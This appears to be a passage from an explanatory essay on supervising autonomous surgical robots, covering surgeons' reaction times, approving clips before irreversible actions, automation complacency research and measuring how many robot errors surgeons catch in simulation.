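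The surgeon then needs time to notice an error and stop the robot. Yee and colleagues limited their instruments to 50 millimetres per second. If the surgeon takes one second to react, an instrument at that speed travels 5 centimetres, a long way inside an abdomen. Keeping the distance to 2 millimetres would mean slowing to 2 millimetres per second, and a 5-centimetre approach would then take 25 seconds instead of one. People who are not watching closely take longer to react. Across 129 studies of automated driving, drivers needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to take back control.

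It would be better for the surgeon to approve each irreversible action before it happens. The robot could hold its clip applier still around the tube until the surgeon confirmed that it was the right tube. This takes a few seconds per clip and requires attention rather than fast reactions, but a surgeon who has approved 500 correct clips in a row may approve the next without looking carefully. The remote assistant who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals was wrong despite having time to answer.

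Laboratory work gives some reason for concern that people supervising automation will miss its failures. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers fly a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engines missed very few. A surgeon who supervises one robot is closer to that last group, though failures were far more common in the experiment than anyone would accept in surgery.

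If a policy made a dangerous error once in 1,000 operations, a surgeon who performed 200 a year would encounter one about every five years, which is too rarely to stay practised at catching them. Hospitals could have surgeons supervise simulated operations in which the robot makes mistakes at unpredictable moments, and manufacturers could use the same sessions to measure how many mistakes surgeons catch and how quickly. If surgeons caught 90 of 100 inserted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 82% and 95%. Without such a measurement, an assessor has no basis for assuming that supervision removes most of the risk, especially from errors that cause harm in under a second.
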